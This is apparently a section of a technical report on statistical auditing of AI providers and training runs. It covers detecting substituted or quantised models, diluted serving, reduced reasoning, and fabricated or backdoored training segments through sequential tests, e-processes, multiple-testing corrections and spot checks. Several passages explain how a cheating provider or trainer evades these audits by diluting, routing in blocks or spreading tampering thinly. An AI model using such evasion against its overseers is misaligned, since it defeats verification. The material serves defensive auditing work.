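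The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model. The restricted AUC is the partial AUC for false-accusation rates below 1%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, restricted AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, restricted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
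| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's headline result, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, is the full AUC for 4-bit weights. The restricted AUC can be much lower. With 300 tokens from a copy with an 8-bit cache, the full AUC is 0.92, but the restricted AUC is close to chance.

These token counts may also be too low for a real audit because they come from random batches. A batch drawn from hundreds of different answers avoids most of the correlation between neighbouring tokens, but 300 consecutive tokens in an audit could come from a single answer. A verifier who plans to judge single answers should therefore calibrate on whole answers.

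Choosing the cap well can reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. Without a cap, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score is 0.02 both for an honest A100 and for an altered copy with an 8-bit cache. The A100's average comes largely from a few very high scores, while the altered copy's comes more from moderate ones. One token in 1,000 scores above 4.0 on the A100 and above 1.8 for the altered copy. A cap therefore lowers the A100's average more, which helps separate the two. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap exceeded by 0.1% of honest tokens generally works well for detecting reduced precision.

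Mixed hardware has the same effect as the shared part in the correlation formula. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 gives Qwen3-30B-A3B an average score that rounds to 0.00, which is below the honest A100's. When the honest pool includes the A100, the full AUC for detecting this change is only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, and the restricted AUC stays at chance. Adding tokens only makes the estimate of the difference between GPUs more precise. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough.

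A verifier can get stronger evidence from each token instead of checking more tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tested having the provider send a short summary of the model's internal activations. Both sides use a shared random matrix to compress thousands of activation values into a few numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two summaries. The summaries differ slightly even when the tokens match, so two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights. A verifier without the shared seed can only measure how improbable the provider's tokens are, and needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect reduced precision as a verifier with the seed.

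### When to use averages and when to use extremes

An average works best when tampering affects most of the scores a little. If tampering affects a few scores a lot, a test that uses only extreme scores can do better. For example, a verifier could flag a run when any of its 1,000 intervals scores above 4, which happens in 3.1% of honest runs if scores are independent. The table compares this test with a test of the combined score at the same false-accusation rate.

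| Tampering | Power of the combined score | Power of the extreme-score test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 intervals, each raised by 0.2 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 100 intervals, each raised by 2 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 intervals, each raised by 5 | 39% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, the ten altered intervals add 50 to a sum whose standard deviation is 32, so the increase can easily be mistaken for chance variation. But an honest interval almost never scores above 4, while each altered one has an 84% chance of doing so.

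Karvonen and colleagues saw this with a simulated software bug that ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the two most likely candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, the average score couldn't separate the bug from honest noise. Setting every score below the honest pool's 99.99th percentile to zero and averaging what remained gave a restricted AUC of 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

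The tail statistic may detect the faulty software better than the average because of tokens that the verifier's sampling limits rule out. The faulty software produces about 31 of these in 10,000 tokens, compared with at most 12 in the honest runs in the pool. The 20 or so extra tokens have little effect on an average over thousands of small scores, but the tail statistic still reflects them.

A tail statistic depends on the rarest honest scores, which are the hardest to calibrate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend monitoring several statistics at once, but a verifier who does so has to count each one as a separate test when setting the false-accusation rate.

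### Planning the number of queries

A customer who can only send prompts pays for each query, so it helps to know in advance how many an audit needs. IRIS, the random-string method with which Zhang and colleagues compared providers on OpenRouter, calculates this number before sending the suspect service anything:

1. The verifier collects random strings from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to recognise each model.
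2. An answer's score is the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability that the advertised model wrote it. The verifier averages this over *m* answers.
3. Using batches of up to four answers, the verifier measures the ranking error, which is the probability that an honest batch scores higher than a substitute's batch (one minus the AUC).
4. The verifier plots the logarithm of this error against *m*, fits a straight line and extends it to the target error. To be cautious, the calculation uses the low end of the uncertainty range for how fast the error falls.
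5. The verifier picks the prompt that needs the fewest queries for the hardest substitute, then fixes that number and the thresholds.

The line is roughly straight because each independent answer multiplies the error by about the same factor. If the error is 20% with one answer, 10% with two, and keeps halving, six answers bring it below 1%. Longer answers can't reliably replace more queries, because the symbols within one answer depend on each other. In one test, the classifier identified the model from a single answer 100% of the time when the answer had 32 symbols, but 83% when it had 128.

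In tests on six sizes of the Qwen3 model, 68% of the predicted errors were within a factor of two of the measured errors. With the least informative prompt tested and an average of nine queries per model pair, dividing the queries according to the pilot met the target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

### How dilution raises the number of queries

A provider can make detection harder by dilution, serving the substitute on only a fraction ε of requests. If the substitute's answers in the running example score 2 higher on average, dilution lowers the average shift to 2ε. The combined score grows with √*n*, so the verifier needs roughly 1/ε² times as many answers to compensate. Cutting the substitute's share from 10% to 1% therefore makes the audit about 100 times as long.

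The cost rises more slowly if the substitute sometimes gives itself away. Suppose a fraction *q* of its answers contain a "tell", something that an honest answer never contains. One query then reveals a tell with probability ε*q*, and the probability of seeing none in *m* queries is (1 − ε*q*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*qm*). To keep this below a miss probability β, the verifier needs:

*m* = ln(1/β) / (ε*q*)

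The number of answers the tell test needs grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The table gives the number needed for 95% power. The average-score test has a false-accusation rate of 1%. The tell test uses the invented score from the previous section, which identifies 30% of tampered cases and never flags honest ones.

| Share of requests served by the substitute | Answers needed, average score | Answers needed, tells |
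|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | about 450 | 99 |
| 1% | about 40,000 | 998 |

The advantage disappears if honest answers also contain tells. With an honest tell rate of *a*, dilution raises the expected count by *m*ε(*q* − *a*), while the standard deviation of an honest count is √(*ma*(1 − *a*)). The increase has to exceed a fixed multiple of this standard deviation, so *m* must again grow as 1/ε².

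Zhang and colleagues count an answer as a sign of substitution when its score exceeds a high threshold. They mixed real answers from pairs of commercial models to simulate dilution. To reach an AUC of 0.95, the median pair needed about 8 queries when the substitute served 40% of requests, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. This matches the 1/ε law, since the number of queries doubles each time the substitute's share ε halves.

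An accusation at a stated error rate requires more data. To keep the total false-accusation rate below 5% over *m* queries, the rate of tells in honest answers must be below 5%/*m*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 60 honest answers per planned query, even if none contains a tell. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 honest answers support an audit of at most 16 queries, and 10,000 support at most 166.

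Their large trial therefore used a test that allows for a fixed honest tell rate, with 80 queries per audit. It covered the 218 of 272 model pairs with a clear enough difference in tell rates:

| Share of requests served by the substitute | Audits flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (honest) | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |

The planned budgets were often too small. In a separate check in which a substitute answered 30% of requests, Zhang and colleagues chose budgets meant to give 90% power, averaging 112 queries. Average power was 73%, and only 17.8% of the usable pairs reached the 90% target. They attribute the shortfall to having only about 33 answers per pair to estimate the tell rates.

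Correlation also weakens the test if a provider sends requests to the substitute in blocks instead of at random. In a simulation with 80 queries and 30% of requests going to the substitute, power fell from 100% with independent routing to 77% with blocks of about 16 requests, because 80 queries then cover only about five blocks. The false-accusation rate didn't rise, since an honest provider has no substitute blocks.

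### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A verifier who fixes the number of queries in advance wastes some of them when the evidence is clear early. But the verifier can't recalculate an ordinary p-value after each result and stop once it falls below 5%, because the 5% error rate applies to a single look. Every further look gives an honest party's score another chance to cross the threshold. If a verifier reruns a two-sided 5% test on the accumulated evidence after each of 1,000 independent intervals, about 53% of honest trainers will fail at least once. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a verifier who keeps looking indefinitely will reject a true null hypothesis with probability one.

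Abraham Wald solved this problem in 1945 with the sequential probability ratio test. The verifier starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio of each new score. There are two boundaries:

- Flag the party when the product reaches power/α.
- Clear the party when it falls to (1 − power)/(1 − α).

The upper boundary limits false flags because every sequence that ends in a flag is at least power/α times as probable under tampering as under honesty. These sequences have a total probability of at most 1 under tampering, so their total probability under honesty is at most α/power, which is close to α when power is high. Wald's more exact argument accounts for both error rates but assumes the product lands exactly on a boundary, so the error rates are approximate.

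For an α of 1% and a power of 95%, the boundaries are 95 and about 0.05. If tampering adds 0.2 to each independent score, a fixed test needs about 394 intervals. Wald's test needs about 209 on average if the trainer tampered and about 146 if the trainer is honest.

An e-process generalises the upper boundary. It is a running number that is never negative and whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the verifier stops. The verifier flags the party if the number reaches 1/α. The number is like the verifier's balance in a bet against the party's honesty, which starts at $1 and cannot grow on average if the party is honest. With α = 1%, the threshold is $100. If the balance reached $100 for more than 1% of honest parties, a verifier who always stopped there would average more than $1, which the bet does not allow. The chance of flagging an honest party is therefore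 at most α however often the verifier checks, a result called Ville's inequality.

The product of likelihood ratios is an e-process when the null hypothesis is a single known distribution. The following invented run uses the original example, where tampering adds 2. It also includes a simpler bet, where the verifier stakes half the current money on each score being above the honest median of 0. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. This bet is also fair, because an honest score is equally likely to be above or below 0.

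| Interval | Score | Its likelihood ratio | Running product | Simpler bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 36.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 330 | 7.6 |

At an α of 1%, the verifier can stop at the fifth interval, when the running product passes 100. The simpler bet would need 12 wins in a row. It ignores the size of each score, but the verifier can use it without knowing how tampering changes the scores.

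Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of sequential test on random strings, with an α of 5%, a limit of 200 queries and 2,000 simulated streams. The e-process flagged 0.45% of honest streams and Wald's test flagged 2.35%, both well below α. When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, the e-process detected it more than 99% of the time. It stopped after an average of about 28 queries for a different size of the same model and 68 for a more distinct model. For a small temperature change, which IRIS isn't meant to detect, it flagged under 1% of streams and nearly always ran to the 200-query limit.

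Many verifiers can sample from a model but can't calculate the probability of an answer. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, build an e-process for this case. For each new answer, the verifier generates *K* fresh answers under the null hypothesis, gives all *K* + 1 a positive score, and multiplies the running evidence by:

(new answer's score) / (average of all *K* + 1 scores)

If the null is true, the new answer is exchangeable with the fresh ones, so this factor averages exactly 1. For example, if the new answer scores 6 and ten fresh answers average 1, the factor is about 4.1. A poor scoring function slows the audit but doesn't cause extra false accusations, as long as the verifier chooses it before seeing the new answer.

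Cortinovis and colleagues used this method to estimate what share of requests a substitute served, in 200 simulated streams of 300 real answers. They also recalculated an IRIS-style confidence interval after every answer. The interval should exclude the true share at most 10% of the time, but it did so more often, while the e-process stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues designed the IRIS interval for a number of queries fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly caused the extra errors.

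An e-process protects against the false alarms that come from checking results repeatedly, but not against those that come from misdescribing the noise in honest runs. With the same 0.2 shift and a correlation of 0.01 between intervals, the product of likelihood ratios tends to rise whenever the noise shared by all of a run's intervals is above 0.1, which is true of 16% of honest runs. If the verifier kept collecting data, the test would eventually flag nearly all of that 16%.

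The choice of null hypothesis also determines what a sequential test can prove. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether resellers deliver the amount of reasoning that customers pay for. Its SWAP method sends the same problem at the paid setting and at a lower one, and bets that the paid answer will be better. The null hypothesis is that the reseller cheats by secretly lowering the paid setting. Such a reseller treats both requests alike, so each comparison is a fair coin toss. Seven wins in a row would then have a probability of 0.8%, so 14 requests can be enough to certify a service.

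Like equivalence testing, SWAP puts the burden of proof on the party being checked, so failing to earn a certificate is not evidence of cheating. It could certify only 20 of the 27 models tested, and even an honest reseller of one of the other seven would fail.

### The cumulative test for thinly spread tampering

A trainer who knows that the verifier looks for unusual intervals can spread the tampering over the whole run. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with an operator who removes a little material in each accounting period. For each period, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

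opening stock + net inflow − closing stock

When inspectors add up the balances for several periods, each closing stock cancels against the next opening stock, along with its measurement error. The total depends only on the first stock, the last stock and the flows between them.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) treats the inspection as a game. The inspector chooses a test with a given false-alarm rate to maximise the probability of detection, and the operator divides a fixed total between periods to minimise that probability. The inspector's best choice is to test the cumulative total.

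By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the inspector knew the operator's plan, the best test would give more weight to periods where the plan removes a lot relative to the measurement error. The operator therefore wants a plan against which the best test weights all periods equally, which means adding up their measurements. The operator can't gain by switching plans against this test, because every plan that removes the same total shifts the sum by the same amount.

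If the intervals are independent and equally noisy, the trainer's best plan is to spread the total evenly. Suppose a trainer has to add a total of 200 to the scores of 1,000 intervals. If it puts the whole total into 100 intervals, a verifier who knows which ones can test those alone and get a combined score of 200/√100 = 20. If it spreads the total evenly, even a fully informed verifier can get only 200/√1,000 ≈ 6.3. A verifier who doesn't know the plan can use the plain sum over all 1,000 intervals, which gives 6.3 in both cases.

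The same reasoning shows that correlation limits every test of these scores, not just the plain sum. If every pair of intervals has a correlation of 0.01, spreading the tampering evenly is still the trainer's best plan and summing is still the best test against it, so no other test can do better than the 1.9 calculated earlier.

Avenhaus and Zamir's simplest model rests on assumptions that a verifier has to check:

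- The operator needs a fixed total. Anything less is worthless, and anything more has no extra effect.
- The operator fixes the plan at the start and can't change it.
- The inspector raises an alarm only at the end, because early detection has no extra value.
- The measurement errors follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations.

The middle two assumptions fit a verifier who checks a finished training log, since the trainer has already acted and the verifier can see the whole record. Knowing the distribution of errors depends on calibrating with whole honest runs. The fixed total is the most doubtful assumption. A trainer who skips work to save money gains roughly in proportion to the amount skipped, but one who plants a backdoor might need to alter only a few intervals. If ten intervals raised by 5 are enough, the total is only 50, and the combined score catches 39%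 of such runs at a 3.1% false-accusation rate. The verifier would also need a test for extreme scores.

Avenhaus and Zamir also study a game in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon a diversion after seeing a suspicious balance. They found its equations too complex to solve exactly, so they give numerical solutions. Auditing a run in progress and letting the trainer see the interim scores is closer to this game, so the proof for the cumulative test doesn't carry over.

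## Testing thousands of layers and checkpoints

A combined score can show that a whole run is unusual, but to locate the tampering, the verifier has to score smaller pieces. Suppose that in the running example the verifier re-runs all 1,000 intervals and scores each of the 96 layers separately in each interval, scaled as before, and that tampering adds 2 to an affected layer's score. That makes 96,000 tests. At the 1% threshold of 2.33, an honest trainer gets about 960 flags.

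If any single flag can lead to an accusation, every extra test raises the chance of falsely accusing an honest trainer. Lu and colleagues could test nine configurations without correcting for multiple comparisons only because they require all nine tests to reject the null hypothesis before making an accusation.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, *m*, and flags only p-values of α/*m* or less. The probability of at least one false flag can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. This is true however the tests depend on each other, as long as each p-value is valid.

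Holm's method can flag slightly more layers than Bonferroni's. The verifier sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, flagging layers until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose *h* of the tests concern honest layers. When the method reaches the first of these, at least *h* tests remain, so the limit is at most α/*h*. By Bonferroni's argument, the smallest of *h* honest p-values is that low with probability at most α. The chance of flagging any honest layer is therefore at most α, again with no extra condition.

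The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. The verifier chooses a target rate *q* and finds the largest rank *k* at which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *kq*/*m*. The verifier then flags the *k* smallest p-values. The table below shows the results of all three methods on five invented p-values, with α and *q* at 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
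|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Bonferroni flags one test, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg three.

Benjamini–Hochberg requires the p-values to be independent, or positively dependent in the sense that a higher p-value in one honest test never makes the others tend to be lower. Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are never fully independent, because unusually low calibration scores make every party look worse. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in testing many points together. Bates and colleagues proved that the dependence is positive in the required sense, so the method still works.

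Their proof assumes that the honest scores themselves are independent, as scores from unrelated providers might be. It doesn't cover the layers of one model, because errors in one layer carry into later ones. To allow for any form of dependence, the verifier can divide *q* by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is about 12 for 96,000 tests.

The next table shows what each rule would find if the trainer had tampered with 960 of the 96,000 layer scores and the scores were independent. It leaves out Holm's method, which hardly differs from Bonferroni here because even after 1,000 flags, Holm's limit has only risen from α/96,000 to α/95,000.

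| Rule | Tampered scores flagged, tampering adds 2 | Honest scores flagged | Tampered scores flagged, tampering adds 4 | Honest scores flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for each test | 357 | 950 | 915 | 950 |
| Bonferroni, 1% overall | 0.7 | 0.01 | 112 | 0.01 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 16 | 2 | 778 | 86 |

Bonferroni finds so little because it allows each test a false-flag rate of only about one in 10 million, so a score must reach about 5.2 to be flagged. A modest calibration set can't show whether honest scores exceed 5.2 that rarely. Getting a low enough conformal p-value would take 9.6 million honest scores, or 100 complete honest runs, even if every layer had the same distribution. Relying on the bell curve instead is risky, because if honest scores follow the heavier-tailed Student's *t* distribution from the calibration section, 0.14% of them exceed 5.2, and an honest trainer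 would get about 139 flags instead of almost certainly none.

### Which error rate suits which decision

To decide whether a trainer tampered anywhere, the verifier should control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag across all the layers and checkpoints tested. A single false flag is enough to accuse an honest trainer, even if every other layer passes.

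If a trainer is completely honest, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of getting at least one flag. A verifier who runs Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% and accuses anyone with a flag may therefore accuse up to 10% of honest trainers.

The false discovery rate is more useful once the verifier has good evidence of tampering and wants to know which layers to inspect. In the table, Benjamini–Hochberg flags 864 layer scores, of which about 86 are false positives. That is acceptable here because a false positive only wastes some of the engineers' time. But the verifier can't conclude from the list that the trainer altered any particular layer.

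A marketplace deciding which providers to investigate can use the same method with one p-value for each provider. Suppose it checks 200 providers at a *q* of 10%, and that cheats always get p-values near zero. If two providers cheat, the method flags each honest provider with a probability of about 0.1%. If 100 cheat, that rises to about 5%, because the p-value limit increases with the number of flags. An honest provider's risk therefore depends on how many of its competitors cheat. That is tolerable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but a marketplace that publicly accuses the flagged providers of cheating should use Bonferroni or Holm across the providers instead.

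The calibration set must also be large enough for the number of providers. A lone cheat among 200 providers can be flagged only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less, which requires at least 1,999 honest runs. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so one unlucky set could put many honest providers on the list together. To reduce this risk, Bates and colleagues propose raised p-values for a particular calibration set. Once the set is fixed, these p-values are independent for unrelated providers, and any of the three corrections can use them.

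### Using the highest score in each honest run

A verifier can avoid both the extreme tail and the question of dependence by treating a whole run as one observation:

1. Use some honest runs to scale each layer's scores, so that naturally noisy layers don't dominate.
2. For each remaining honest run, compute all 96,000 scores and keep only the highest.
3. Do the same for the run under test.
4. Compute the conformal p-value of its highest score among the honest highest scores.

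If the runs are exchangeable, the p-value is valid however the scores depend on each other across layers and intervals, because the honest runs contain the same dependence. If the 96 layers always moved together, there would in effect be only 1,000 tests, and the right threshold for a 1% family-wise error rate would be about 4.3 instead of 5.2. The method automatically gives this lower threshold. If tampering adds 4 to the score of one layer, the lower threshold raises the power to detect it from 12% to 40%.

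A test at the 1% level needs at least 99 honest runs, not counting those used for scaling, which is far too many for a large model if each one requires complete retraining. The verifier can reduce the work by checking, for example, ten random intervals in every run and taking the highest of the resulting 960 scores, as long as the accused trainer's run is tested in exactly the same way.

A related method, named after Westfall and Young, sets its threshold by shuffling the labels "suspect" and "honest" among whole runs and recording the largest difference in any layer after each shuffle. Scores from one run stay together, so the shuffles preserve the dependence between them. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compares this threshold with the one a verifier would choose if they knew the true distribution. The method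 needs several runs from the suspect, but a trainer usually supplies only one.

### Combining p-values when the pattern of tampering is unknown

The highest score ignores everything except one layer. If the verifier only wants to know whether the trainer tampered anywhere, combining all the p-values may give more power. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

*F* = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ)

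For independent honest tests, *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. The Cauchy combination test of Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, instead averages a transformation that turns very small p-values into enormous numbers:

*T* = average of tan((0.5 − *p*ᵢ)π), and combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(*T*)/π

Fisher's method adds up weak evidence from many layers, while the Cauchy test mostly reflects the few smallest p-values. Suppose one of ten layers has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other nine have 0.5. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.057, and the Cauchy test gives 0.001. If all ten layers have a p-value of 0.1, Fisher's method gives 0.0008 and the Cauchy test gives 0.1.

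Higher criticism looks for an excess of moderately small p-values. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's score measures the excess in standard deviations:

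√*N* × (fraction significant at level *a* − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*))

Here the score is −0.43, so the scientist has found nothing. Donoho and Jin compute the score at every level *a* up to a half and take the highest value. This maximum needs its own threshold, which they found by simulation. For the version they recommend, which skips p-values below 1/*N*, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 4 and hardly changes between 1,000 and 125,000 tests.

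The table gives approximate powers for four patterns of tampering in the running example, assuming independent scores and a false-accusation rate of 1%.

| Tampering among the 96,000 scores | Fisher | Highest score | Cauchy | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scores, each raised by 6 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 90% |
| 96 scores, each raised by 3 | 33% | 75% | about 85% | over 98% |
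| 960 scores, each raised by 2 | over 99.9% | 49% | about 75% | over 99.9% |
| All scores, each raised by 0.02 | 99.9% | 1% | 1% | over 80% |

Higher criticism does well in every row, as theory predicts. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) proves that, for large numbers of independent normal scores, it succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, without requiring, as that test does, knowing how many scores changed and by how much. The Cauchy test does at least as well as the highest score in each row, which *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021) proved for large numbers of tests under some conditions. Fisher's weakness in the first two rows is also well known. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) notes that the method is optimal by one large-sample measure but can have poor power when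 only some of the tests carry a signal.

Using only the highest layer score, which has the smallest p-value, almost always catches a trainer who plants a backdoor by altering ten layer scores. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, are sceptical about using the smallest p-value alone. They show that it is exactly optimal only against a contrived alternative, in which one test is affected and all the others are forced to look less extreme. Altering ten scores is close enough to that alternative for the smallest p-value to be useful, even though it is not exactly optimal.

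Dependence between the p-values changes the ranking and harms Fisher's method most. Bates and colleagues analyzed p-values that share a calibration set of *n* scores, where any two have a correlation of only 1/(*n* + 2). Even so, with three times as many tests as calibration scores, Fisher's method at a stated false-positive rate of 5% flags 20.5% of honest batches, and more than 71.7% for the worst tenth of calibration sets. By the same formula, a verifier with 1,000 calibration scores and 96,000 tests at a stated rate of 1% would accuse about 41% of honest trainers. Bates and colleagues give a corrected formula that accounts for the shared calibration set but not for dependence between layers.

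The Cauchy test is much less sensitive to dependence among the p-values. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that the test's null distribution is exactly the same whether the p-values are independent or all identical. Liu and Xie proved that between these extremes the formula becomes accurate as α gets smaller, provided that every pair of underlying scores is jointly normal. In simulations with 150 correlation patterns, the formula was already close at moderately small α. In their power comparison on sets of 20 to 60 tests, higher criticism lost much of its power as the correlation rose towards 0.4, while the Cauchy test remained powerful throughout.

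For layers of one model, it is safest to choose a combining method for its power and judge its result against honest runs instead of using its textbook formula. The verifier computes the combined statistic for each whole honest run and ranks the accused run's value among them, as with the highest score. If there are too few honest runs for this, the Cauchy test is the best of the four to use with its own formula, though it would miss tampering spread thinly across many layers.

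### A relay audit that uses the Cauchy test

In October 2026, Miao and colleagues published a method for auditing relays. The verifier asks the relay to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The verifier asks five such questions 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. A chi-squared test compares the answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted service, and the Cauchy test combines the five p-values. They chose the Cauchy test because the five tests may be dependent, and because a relay might recognise some of the questions and send only those to the genuine model.

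A controlled trial used 16 models from ten families, pairing each as the advertised model with each of the other 15 as its substitute. The trial audited each of the 240 pairs 1,000 times. The average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 for honest services and between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most substitutes. The hardest case was Hy3 substituted for GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four models with reported costs, an audit costs less than five cents.

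At a 5% significance level, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for each of those four models. This doesn't establish a low false-accusation rate, because the figure averages one honest service with 15 substitutes and could still be 99.5% if the honest service failed 8% of its audits.

Miao and colleagues also raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, so the combined p-value can't be lower than that. This limits how many relays a verifier can test. With a Bonferroni correction at 1%, a verifier who checked 200 relays would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less to flag one, so the test could never flag any of them.

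Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a null hypothesis that leaves out permitted settings. Miao and colleagues changed the settings in 26 ways without changing the model, and ran 100 audits for each combination they tried. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as an added persona. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes.

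### Spot checks of a training run

Suppose a verifier re-runs *k* random segments of a training log in which the trainer fabricated a share *s*. Each check misses the fabrication with probability 1 − *s*, so the probability that at least one catches it is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

SciCheck, published by Nguyen and colleagues in November 2026, is based on this formula. The trainer first posts a blueprint to a tamper-evident ledger, fixing the data, architecture and settings. After each pass through the data, the trainer also posts a hash that commits them to that pass's checkpoints. The verifier then re-runs ten random 50-step segments. In a separate statistical check, the verifier compares the trainer's reported gradients with those from its own reference run under the same blueprint.

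The evaluation covered 2,700 training runs, including those from two control experiments that changed only the verifier's reference run. The main experiment used 1,620 runs of three small models, each with at most about 500,000 parameters. SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted labels. It rejected no honest runs for two of the models and 4.4% for the third, an image classifier. An F1 score combines the share of tampered runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct. SciCheck's F1 scores for the three models were 0.966, 0.976 and 0.906, compared with 0.40 for rejecting every run.

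The only tampered runs that passed were fabricated ones:

| Share of the run fabricated | Should pass ten checks, by the formula | Did pass ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten checks covered a fabricated segment, so the pass rate exceeded the formula's prediction mostly by chance.

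SciCheck rejects a run if any of its checks fails, so a second check can add false rejections, as it did for the image classifier. Without the statistical check, that model's F1 score would have been higher, at 0.922. The spot check is also a highest-score test, because a run fails if its largest error exceeds the tolerance. But Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance from one honest run, and for the image classifier it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the run. Calibrating on several honest runs, as they suggest for the statistical check, would make the tolerance more stable.

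Spot checks are quick once the reference run exists. Checking ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, whereas the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model.

To catch a trainer who fabricated 10% of the segments with a probability of 99%, the verifier needs 44 checks, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 1%. The formula says nothing about honest trainers. If each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging an honest segment, then 44 independent checks accuse 1 − 0.999⁴⁴, or 4.3%, of honest trainers. Two remedies are available:

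- The verifier can lower the false-flag rate for each check to about 0.023%, which brings the total back to 1%. In the running example, this means a threshold of 3.5.
- The verifier can accuse only after two flags. With 64 checks, this rule still catches 99% of trainers who fabricated a tenth of the run, and it accuses only 0.2% of honest ones. It depends on the flags being independent, however. If the tolerance is too tight for an honest trainer's hardware, two flags are almost as likely as one.

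The formula also assumes that a check never misses a fabricated segment. That's reasonable when the trainer skipped the work entirely, because the re-run then ends far from the reported weights. For subtler tampering, the verifier has to multiply *s* by the power of a single check. In the running example, a threshold of 3.09 gives a power of 14%, so 44 checks catch tampering in a tenth of the intervals only 46% of the time. Reaching 99% would take about 330 checks, which would also flag 28% of honest trainers. A verifier facing this kind of tampering should add up the scores instead of waiting for one to cross a threshold.

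Random checks are also weak against a trainer who needs to alter only one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor. If a training run has 1,000 segments, checking 44 of them at random finds the altered one 4.4% of the time.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by dividing the run into a grid of layers and steps, so that the verifier can re-run a few layers at a time. This helps a lot when tampering changes a whole row of the grid. Suppose the trainer in the running example skips one interval, which changes all 96 of its layers. A verifier who re-runs ten complete intervals detects the skip 1% of the time. Re-running 960 single-layer cells scattered across the grid takes about the same computing and detects it 62% of the time.

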